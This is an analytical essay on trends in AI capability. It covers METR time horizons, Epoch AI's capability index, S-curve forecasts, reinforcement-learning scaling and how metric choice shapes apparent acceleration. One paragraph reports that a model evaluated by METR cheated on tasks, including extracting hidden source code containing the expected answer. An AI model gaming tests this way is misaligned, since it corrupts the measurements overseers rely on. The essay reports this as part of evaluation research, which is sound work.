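Progress fell behind the long-term trend during 2023 and early 2024. By October 2024, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't write out long chains of thought had recovered about half of the lost ground. By this measure, the reasoning models of 2025 mostly returned the frontier to the trend. The slowdown may also make the evidence for a break on the ECI look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, so it covers the same slow period and may understate the normal pace.

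The single line fits the newer tasks less well, with GPT-4 about six months behind it and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each about four months ahead. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or from two months behind the line to more than eleven ahead, so its lead could be noise. But Kwa and colleagues note that these errors are highly correlated between models, since an easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates together, and they trust the slope more than any one horizon. In both sets of estimates, the misses have been rising since 2024. If the lead passes about nine months, twice the typical miss, and keeps growing, the single line has failed.

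### Replies to the evidence of faster growth

Kwa and colleagues themselves found o3 above their long-run trend (p = 0.006, meaning a gap that large would rarely arise by chance alone). They said this might mean a faster trend in 2024 and early 2025. METR's later estimates for the period since 2024 also show much shorter doubling times. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says these estimates confirm a speed-up that was previously based on six data points.

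A defender of the single trend line can reply that a window starting in 2024 begins at the bottom of the slump, so some of the speedup is recovery. Part of it also comes from METR's new task set, which cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This steepened the recent trend although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The longest horizon estimates are also the least certain, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

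These replies explain some of the acceleration, but another correction points the other way. Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings were easy in the range that includes the recovery from GPT-4o's 9 minutes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29, so that recovery may have taken little real improvement. Each doubling is harder in the range of the later climb from o1's 39 minutes to several hours. If anything, the raw horizons therefore understate how much faster ability grew once reasoning models arrived.

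The continued-scaling view could still hold even if reasoning models caused a one-time jump, because a jump changes forecasts much less than a change in the growth rate does. Kwa and colleagues gave an example that starts with o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years. Starting from half the horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years.

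They were more cautious about the slope than people who cite their straight line tend to be. They suggested that developers' use of reinforcement learning to train models for long sequences of actions might explain the growth since 2024. This training might raise the growth rate for years, because post-training may be a more efficient way to lengthen horizons than pretraining, or it might give a one-time boost from the easiest gains, after which growth would slow. They thought a lasting speed-up more likely.

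## The view that reasoning was a temporary surge

Ge and colleagues think the data support a temporary boost from reasoning training about as well as they support the lasting speed-up that Kwa and colleagues favoured. In Ge and colleagues' account, the gains from pretraining have already levelled off and the gains from reasoning soon will too, after which time horizons will stop growing unless developers find another breakthrough.

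A milder version of this view predicts only that progress will return to its pre-2024 pace. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* expects this slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, and they would stay about two years ahead of that trend after the slowdown.

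### Two S-curves that multiply into an exponential

Ge and colleagues write a model's 50% time horizon as

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is base ability, which covers pretraining and any later training that doesn't involve reasoning, and r is the quality of the model's reasoning. The paper sets r to zero for models without reasoning training. Both b and r depend only on the release date, and each follows an S-curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that set the scale. The two parts multiply because, in the paper's account, reasoning needs a strong base model and then makes that model much more capable.

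In the invented example below, base ability reaches half its ceiling in year 4 and reasoning does so in year 7. The base horizon in year t is 81/(1 + 3^(4−t)) minutes, and reasoning multiplies it by 1 + 27/(1 + 3^(7−t)).

| Year | Base horizon (minutes) | Reasoning multiplier | Horizon (minutes) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0× |
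| 2 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 3.0× |
| 3 | 20 | 1.3 | 27 | 3.0× |
| 4 | 41 | 2.0 | 80 | 3.0× |
| 5 | 61 | 3.7 | 225 | 2.8× |
| 6 | 73 | 7.8 | 565 | 2.5× |
| 7 | 78 | 14.5 | 1,133 | 2.0× |
| 8 | 80 | 21 | 1,700 | 1.5× |
| 9 | 81 | 25 | 2,041 | 1.2× |

On a logarithmic axis, the points up to year 5 lie almost on a straight line, although base ability grew only 1.5-fold in the last of those years. Extending that line at threefold growth a year gives about 18,000 minutes in year 9, which is nine times too high.

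The example is this smooth only because reasoning starts to matter just as growth in base ability slows. If reasoning had arrived two or three years later, growth would have stalled and then recovered. METR's estimates look a little like that, so this model can explain the slump before o1-preview, which would have to be noise under a single exponential trend.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections, the points where each curve is rising fastest and has reached half its ceiling. The product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and after the last inflection it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. With two curves, the growth rate roughly halves when one has levelled off and goes to zero when both have. The fitted formula can produce a speed-up like the one after 2024 because its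 reasoning term is zero until the first reasoning model, but the theorem can't because every curve in it climbs from the start.

### What the fits found

Ge and colleagues used 15 record-setting models from METR's original data, ranging from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit puts the inflection of base ability on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, and the inflection of reasoning on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper's date. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons without splitting them into parts, and its inflection falls on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and placed its inflection far in the future.

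Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error. METR reports horizons in minutes, so the square root of that error is a curve's typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) | What the fit minimised or maximised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 | Squared misses in minutes |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 | Likelihood of the models' task results |
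| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 | Squared misses in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Base and reasoning, flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 | Likelihood of the models' task results |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 | Likelihood of the models' task results |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They measured every error on the same models they had used for fitting, and they call the comparison with METR's exponential "not rigorous" because their own curve has more constants. They add that curves fitted to different targets can't be compared fairly on a single measure. Their stated goal was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

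The bottom row shows how much the fitting target matters. The model that multiplies two exponentials reduces to METR's plain exponential when the reasoning contribution is zero, so it could have matched the plain exponential's error. Its error is eight times larger because it was fitted to a different target. Squared misses in minutes give almost all the weight to the newest models. A curve that puts GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2 adds about 0.1 to the total of squared misses, while a curve that misses GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% adds 190. The single S-curve scores best largely because it closely follows a few models from 2025.

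The estimated inflection date for reasoning, June 2026, has a more basic weakness because an S-curve far below its ceiling is nearly identical to an exponential. When an exponential reaches 100 minutes, an S-curve with the same early growth would be at 91 if its ceiling were 1,000 minutes and at 99 if its ceiling were 10,000. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of four, so its data can't distinguish these curves. At most seven of the 15 models are reasoning models, and all of them came out more than six months before the estimated inflection. The date therefore comes mostly from assuming an S-curve.

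### The forecast against later measurements

The single S-curve has already failed, because newer models have passed its ceiling. That ceiling is twice the curve's value at its inflection on 6 June 2025. METR estimated o3's time horizon at 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's at 138 in August, so the curve must have been near 115 minutes at the inflection, which implies a ceiling of just under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes on the same tasks, was above that before the paper came out, though its margin of error is wide. Using METR's newer tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer, would raise the ceiling to about six hours. METR has since estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview.

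The model with separate base and reasoning terms is harder to test. Ge and colleagues report that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards. METR's long-run line reaches roughly 5 to 8 hours on that date, depending on the doubling time. At that point both S-curves are past their inflection points, so each can at most double. The horizon would then level off between 9 and 31 hours, depending on how much the base curve has already flattened.

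Measured horizons rose faster than this projection in early 2026, which counts against it, but its plateau lies at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend the benchmark beyond its longest tasks, which take people up to 30 hours. Near that limit, a few tasks decide the result, so a plateau would be as hard to detect as an acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

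Cheating by the models adds to the problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported both fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

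The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among S-curves that forecasters announced too early, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power growth would level off. It notes that the next model released after the analysis departed from the projected curve. The post recommends Lindy's law for a trend whose causes nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Counting from 2019, that gives AI progress another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

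But the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If reasoning models changed the slope in September 2024, the rule gave the new trend a median of only 20 more months in May 2026, when the post appeared. Ge and colleagues also propose a mechanism, so they aren't treating the trend as unexplained. Their mechanism may still be wrong, and the failure of the single S-curve is stronger evidence against it than one missed model.

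Growth in broader scores hasn't slowed either. In November 2026, five months after the estimated inflection, the ECI was still rising at least as fast as the line for reasoning models predicted. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic and found that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

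These figures include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

Some evidence fits a fading surge. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, a reader observed that 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly with reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3, but at a higher level, as the milder version predicts. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. That comparison covers only four months and includes no equivalent data from before reasoning models, so it can't show a return to an older rate.

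The measurements can't yet refute the general claim, partly because it applies only if no new breakthrough arrives. If horizons keep growing, Ge and colleagues can say that one has arrived, such as AI systems that speed up research, and has replaced reasoning as the source of growth. To test whether reasoning's contribution is fading, researchers would have to measure it separately.

### Progress without a chain of thought

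A June 2026 study measured the time horizons of models that were kept from writing out their reasoning (chain of thought). It found that these horizons doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. That is about twofold growth a year, with a range of 1.4-fold to 4.6-fold.

The interval contains METR's long-run doubling time of about 200 days but not the recent one of about 3.5 months. So progress without visible reasoning has probably been slower than the frontier's recent pace, and it may or may not have been slower than the old trend. If growth without chain of thought carries over fully to ordinary horizons, they would still double about once a year even if the contribution of visible reasoning stopped improving tomorrow. That would be a sharp slowdown from the recent pace of more than three doublings a year, but not a plateau.

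The estimate of one doubling every 373 days is also hard to reconcile with the fitted base curve. On that curve, base ability can double only once more after the inflection in November 2024, and at the estimated rate it would have done so by the end of 2025. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, agrees with Ge and colleagues that the scaling-up of pretraining stalled, but better data and algorithms can improve a base model without a larger training run.

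Horizons without chain of thought are an imperfect measure of base ability, though. Epoch AI attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to reasoning training, and that half remains when the model answers directly. Some of the growth in the June study may therefore come from reasoning training, in which case base models improved more slowly than the 373-day figure suggests.

### A new method on a small budget

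The main reason to expect the surge to end is that developers were scaling up reasoning training from a very small budget, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued in 2025. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, though that figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6 × 10^23 calculations, or about $1 million, on R1's reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs of the time exceeded 10^26. Amodei similarly wrote in his January 2025 essay that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

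If compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months, it takes nine months to go from R1's level to 10^26, an increase of about 170-fold. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so each further tenfold increase takes 20 months. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, as OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3 suggest, the yearly gain from scaling up reasoning training would fall to a fifth of what it was.

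Ord made a more pessimistic argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He calculated from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on the AIME maths exam from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more compute per answer, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers accepted this poor rate because reinforcement learning added little to total training compute. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount.

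A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the next multiplies it by almost ten. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at low cost after GPT-5. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is out of reach.

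One reply is that the charts may make reinforcement learning look less efficient than it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained, so later steps used more compute than early ones. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times more compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which would halve the slope when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Developers could recover some of the lost efficiency by limiting answer length during training.

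Another reply is that Ord's exchange rate applies only to scores that a model could also have reached by thinking longer. On hard tasks, a model's score eventually stops rising, however many tokens it uses. If reinforcement learning raises that limit, the older model could not match the newer one by thinking longer. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning made much longer chains of thought useful, and he thinks this may be its most important legacy. The disagreement is over how far each further increase in reinforcement learning will raise the limit.

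*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the surge view some support. It fits S-shaped curves to the results of reinforcement learning runs totalling more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, which is direct evidence that returns to compute diminish. Better methods or training problems could still raise the ceiling. Epoch AI itself allowed that most of the gains in reasoning models might have come from data and algorithms, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slows. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems to train on.

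Both estimates imply that the cheap phase should have ended by late 2026, but the ECI's growth hasn't slowed. This counts against the budget argument as a forecast of overall progress, although outsiders can't confirm that the phase is over because developers keep their spending on reinforcement learning confidential. It counts less against Ord's own conclusion that further gains would come mostly from using more compute on each answer. If he is right, dangerous skills could keep improving at the same pace in tests with large token budgets, while the same models improve much more slowly for anyone who can't pay for long runs.

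## How the answer depends on the metric

All three views are claims about the shape of a curve, which depends partly on the scale researchers use to measure ability. Steady progress can look smooth on one scale and abrupt on another, so a sudden rise in test scores doesn't by itself show a sudden rise in ability.

### One gain on two tests

Suppose a model's 50% time horizon grows from 30 to 120 minutes over a year, doubling every six months, and an evaluator gives each version a task that takes a person 60 minutes. In METR's formula, p = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), the difference of logarithms goes from −1 to 1. If β is 0.6, the success rate rises from 35% to 65%. If β is 2, it rises from 12% to 88%.

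| Month | Horizon (minutes) | Success rate if β = 0.6 | Success rate if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 42 | 43% | 27% |
| 6 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 85 | 57% | 73% |
| 12 | 120 | 65% | 88% |

The horizon grows at the same rate in both cases. If the developer released only the first and last versions, the gain would look ordinary on a test with a lower β and like a breakthrough on a test with a higher β.

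A pass mark makes the change look even more sudden, because a report that gives only "fail" or "pass" shows no progress before the model passes and a complete change when it does. If the evaluator requires a 70% success rate, the model passes after about 8 months when β is 2 and after about 14 when β is 0.6. If one success in ten independent attempts were enough, the model with β = 2 would have a 72% chance of passing in month 0.

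Capability thresholds, such as the levels OpenAI uses to classify its models' biological abilities, can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Safeguards change all at once when a model crosses a threshold, even if scores have risen gradually for years from one model to the next. A crossing soon after September 2024 is therefore evidence of a break only if it came earlier than the old trend predicted.

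### Whether hard tasks improved more than easy ones

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues traced most "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, to the choice of metric. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar effect could explain why gains since o1-preview seemed to shift towards harder tasks. On METR's data, a statistical model with a single, rising ability reproduced most of that shift. Older models already scored close to the maximum on the easy tasks, so later gains could only appear on the hard ones.

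To see whether anything remained, Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems with human difficulty labels. LiveCodeBench uses no harness (a program that lets a model run commands and use tools). Newer models usually attempt METR's tasks inside newer harnesses, so nobody can separate improvements in the models from improvements in the harnesses there. Meng and colleagues estimated the ability of 66 models from the easy and medium problems alone, then predicted their results on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024 beat the prediction by about 0.40 logits (the units of the bracket in the formula above), which is enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%.

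The change in the pattern of ability is real but modest, and it comes from a single coding benchmark. Most of the newer models had only one attempt at each problem, which adds noise. The extra gain also grew over time rather than appearing in one step. The study doesn't test whether overall ability rose faster after 2024, so it doesn't explain the steeper slope of the ECI.

### What an equal step means on each scale

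The next table shows an invented model whose 50% horizon doubles every six months. The accuracy column shows its results on one-hour tasks, assuming a β of 0.6. Experts average 50% on the same tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ability index gains 5 points per doubling, about as much as the ECI did when Epoch AI launched it.

| Month | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Accuracy | Experts outscored | Ability index |
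|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3 | 23% | 0.4% | 130 |
| 6 | 30 | 6 | 35% | 7% | 135 |
| 12 | 60 | 12 | 50% | 50% | 140 |
| 18 | 120 | 24 | 65% | 93% | 145 |
| 24 | 240 | 48 | 77% | 99.6% | 150 |

The two horizons seem to grow faster and faster, the index rises in a straight line, and accuracy rises almost evenly before it starts to flatten. Rank against experts hardly changes for six months, moves through almost the whole range in the next year, and then stops changing.

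**Raw accuracy** gives every question equal weight. In the middle of the range, equal increases in score can reflect roughly equal gains in ability, but near 0% or 100% a large change in ability barely moves the score. Where a model falls in that range depends on the test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of 142 and scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME but only 19% on FrontierMath. With further progress, the AIME score would soon approach its maximum, while the FrontierMath score could keep rising for much longer.

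**Rank against experts** depends on how widely the experts' scores are spread. If the scores are close together, a small gain takes a model past most of the experts. Rank also depends on who the experts are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes a related point about claims of "human-level" AI, warning that even large international school surveys such as PISA underrepresent the world's population. In a biology test, a model would appear to reach expert level sooner if it were compared with specialists working outside their own subfield, because they would score lower than specialists working within it.

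**Time horizons** have a natural unit, because METR (2026) defines them as amounts of serial human labour. But a task that takes one group of people two hours might take a stronger group one hour. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the length of 29% of the tasks in METR's current set, because METR had no valid measurement. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested METR's curve and a different one on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. It found that the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but that the horizons still depended on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts.

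The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by 2^(−1.39/β), so it is a fifth as long when β is 0.6. If every model had the same β, the two horizons would always grow at the same rate, and even Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the metric, accepts that they have improved at similar rates. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon can still differ between models. Figures in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, put it at 10.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.1 for xAI's Grok 4 and 8.5 for a May 2025 version of R1. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about 27 minutes, whereas a ratio of five would give nearly an hour. The better measure depends on the danger, because an attacker who can retry easily needs a much lower success rate than one who has a single chance.

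**Ability indices** such as the ECI are meant to be linear, but Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to them. The gain from V3 to R1, for example, was large on the ECI but much smaller on METR's software tasks.

### Time horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long each question takes a person. Horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle of that group, which suggests that the recent speed of its series did not come only from its choice of tasks.

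Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. For one of these benchmarks, the creators blamed 75% of the failures they examined on inaccurate mouse clicks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

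The method didn't make sense for some tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. METR therefore excluded benchmarks on which β was below 0.25 for more than half the models. On a freelance programming benchmark, the price of a job didn't predict whether o1 would succeed, so a horizon measured in dollars would have been no better.

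METR also assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, for benchmarks that published only an overall score. This assumption can exaggerate progress. In the first example above, a score of 88% on one-hour tasks means a horizon of 120 minutes if β is 2, but assuming 0.6 gives a horizon of about 10 hours. METR saw this on LiveCodeBench, where the true β is much higher than 0.6. The assumption exaggerated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and made the trend too steep.

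The comparison is good evidence of fast growth across several kinds of intellectual work, but weaker evidence of a break in the trend. LiveCodeBench's data began with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, so it covers only months before reasoning models appeared. METR also warned that benchmarks favour work that is easy to score and train on. None of the nine benchmarks tested dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber. METR listed CVE-Bench, which covers cyber, and ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols, as possible future work.

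### How new tasks moved the old models

Even within software, the choice of tasks changes the slope. METR re-estimated 14 models when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, including these.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
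| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 21 months later, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. The implied doubling times are 5.2 and 3.6 months. At the long-run pace of 196 days per doubling, the extra 1.9 doublings would take about a year.

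The steepening comes from the older models in the series. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the new tasks show slightly less progress than the old ones, 1.4 doublings instead of 1.6. The two GPT-4 estimates also lie in the range of easy doublings that Nguyen and Fithian identified, where a few more or fewer successes can greatly change the estimated horizon. A trend that starts from GPT-4 is therefore especially sensitive to the choice of tasks.

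METR also changed its testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch alone lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly identical results for the three models that METR ran in both. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

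Most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error. One exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The wider set of tasks also made estimates for strong models less uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new series is probably the better guide to recent models, but some of the difference in pace between the two series comes from the change of test.

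### The argument that ability has no natural scale

A change of tasks matters less if researchers can place every task on a common scale of difficulty, but critics doubt that such a scale exists. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that speed-ups and inflection points in benchmark scores reveal nothing real unless the scores have natural units, and most do not. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, develops this objection and applies it to the 2024 acceleration.

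Lewis starts with temperature, where a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any point on the scale. That is why people can say that warming has accelerated. Claims that AI progress is accelerating need a scale with the same property. Time horizons are measured in minutes, but if equal numbers of minutes meant equal gains, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all previous AI progress combined. Plotting the logarithm avoids that conclusion, but it assumes that every doubling is an equal gain.

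The distances between models on the ECI come from the logistic curve that links ability to benchmark scores. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the data about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). He considers this a minor problem, because the broad trend would look much the same. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and discrimination. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank models but not to determine the distances between them.

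This matters for 2024 because the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks came out that year, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The new benchmarks may also have tilted the index towards skills that reasoning models are good at. Lewis suggests that WeirdML fits this account because it is a single benchmark with low discrimination, and progress on it didn't accelerate.

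METR's series could have a similar break between kinds of task. About the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs. If a long job needs ten short actions, raising the success rate of each from 80% to 90% raises that of the whole job from 11% to 35%. Steady improvement would then produce faster gains once a model reached the longer tasks. Lewis finds that a model's horizon closely follows its overall score, doubling about every 6 percentage points, and that scores began rising faster at roughly the point where the short tasks run out.

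One odd result suggests that a single β fits the two groups badly. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. On this account, the ECI and METR's series accelerated together because each joined easier tests to sharper ones, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of a break.

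### How much of the acceleration the objection can explain

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become more discriminating, and Epoch AI's method may have correctly accounted for the change. He didn't refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, partly because that would leave so little data that even a real break might disappear.

Sharper tests could also account for part of the speed-up but are unlikely to account for all of it. Lewis estimates that the ECI would exaggerate recent progress by about 1.5 times if it ignored the change in discrimination completely, or by about 2 times without a penalty that pulls the discrimination estimates towards zero. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is 2.2 times as steep as its line for other models, and the index does not ignore the change completely, because it estimates a separate discrimination for every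 benchmark. A tilt towards reasoning skills could add to the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

Nguyen and Fithian's correction strengthens the case for faster growth in time horizons, but it doesn't test Lewis's explanation, because their model gives all tasks the same discrimination. A model that lets discrimination vary may not settle the question. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate discrimination together with the extra gain on hard tasks after September 2024, they could hardly separate the two, and the estimated gain could switch from positive to negative depending on the calculation's starting values. They fixed discrimination in advance instead, and the gain stayed positive even when they assumed that hard problems discriminated no more sharply than easier ones.

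In the comments on Lewis's post, one reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so a straight line on the first and an exponential on the second describe the same progress.

The tilt towards reasoning matters less for some dangers than for others. Cyber attacks and autonomous software work depend largely on coding and long chains of steps, so an index that gives these more weight may track those risks better than a balanced one. The same index would be a poor guide to practical laboratory skill. Lewis advises replacing broad questions about AI capability with specific ones, and for cyber he suggests looking at incidents, insurance premiums and published vulnerabilities as well as test results.

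Comparing dates is another way to measure a lead without assuming that equal steps on a scale mean equal gains, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which model scored higher or when. DeepSeek's March 2025 revision of V3, which answers directly, scored above o1-preview on the ECI six months after o1-preview's release. Models that answered directly therefore took at most six months to catch up with the first reasoning model, though V3 had learned partly from an early R1's outputs. Dates alone can't show that progress became twice as fast, because the rate also depends on the size of the gains.

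## Autonomy results and the choice of comparison model

Models that answered directly took some months to match o1-preview on the ECI, but on autonomous work they were barely behind it, if at all. METR ran o1-preview and o1-mini on its autonomy and AI research tasks and found that neither exceeded the best public model it had already tested, though it couldn't put a confident upper limit on their abilities. Less than six weeks after o1-preview came out, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that also answered directly and did better. Whether reasoning models look like a leap in autonomy therefore depends heavily on which earlier model a researcher compares them with.

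### Two DeepSeek models on one base

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so a gap between them should mostly reflect reasoning training. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, measured that gap on 76 tasks covering cyberattacks, AI research, ordinary software work and the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Seven of the tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The tasks take people 5 minutes to 8 hours. The evaluators timed specialists on most of them and estimated times for 18 that needed expertise those specialists lacked. R1 attempted almost every task at least five times, with a limit of 10 hours and 8 million tokens per attempt.

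R1's 50% horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's was slightly under 33. That is a gain of 0.08 doublings, which takes about 17 days at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days. DeepSeek released R1 25 days after V3, so on this test reasoning training added no more than the long-run trend predicts for that interval. At an 80% success rate, no model in the comparison could handle tasks longer than 20 minutes.

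The V3 and R1 evaluations weren't perfectly matched. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* describes a test of V3 on 83 tasks, with a limit of only 2 million tokens, and reports a horizon of slightly over 30 minutes. The R1 evaluation dropped some of those tasks, which may be why V3's estimated horizon changed. R1 also had four times V3's token budget, which should have helped R1 if it made any difference.

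On RE-Bench alone, the two models were also close. METR used six of the benchmark's seven problems, because models often did well on the other by luck. Each problem has a score to improve, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a small language model. METR simulated long working times by running R1 for many half-hour stretches and keeping the best result. With 16 hours per problem, R1 performed at the 28th percentile of human experts, while V3 had performed at the 24th with 8 hours. METR's summary puts R1 level with V3 and GPT-4o, although its detailed results place R1 below GPT-4o. V3 also gave feedback on R1's code during R1's runs, which may have hidden some of the difference between them.

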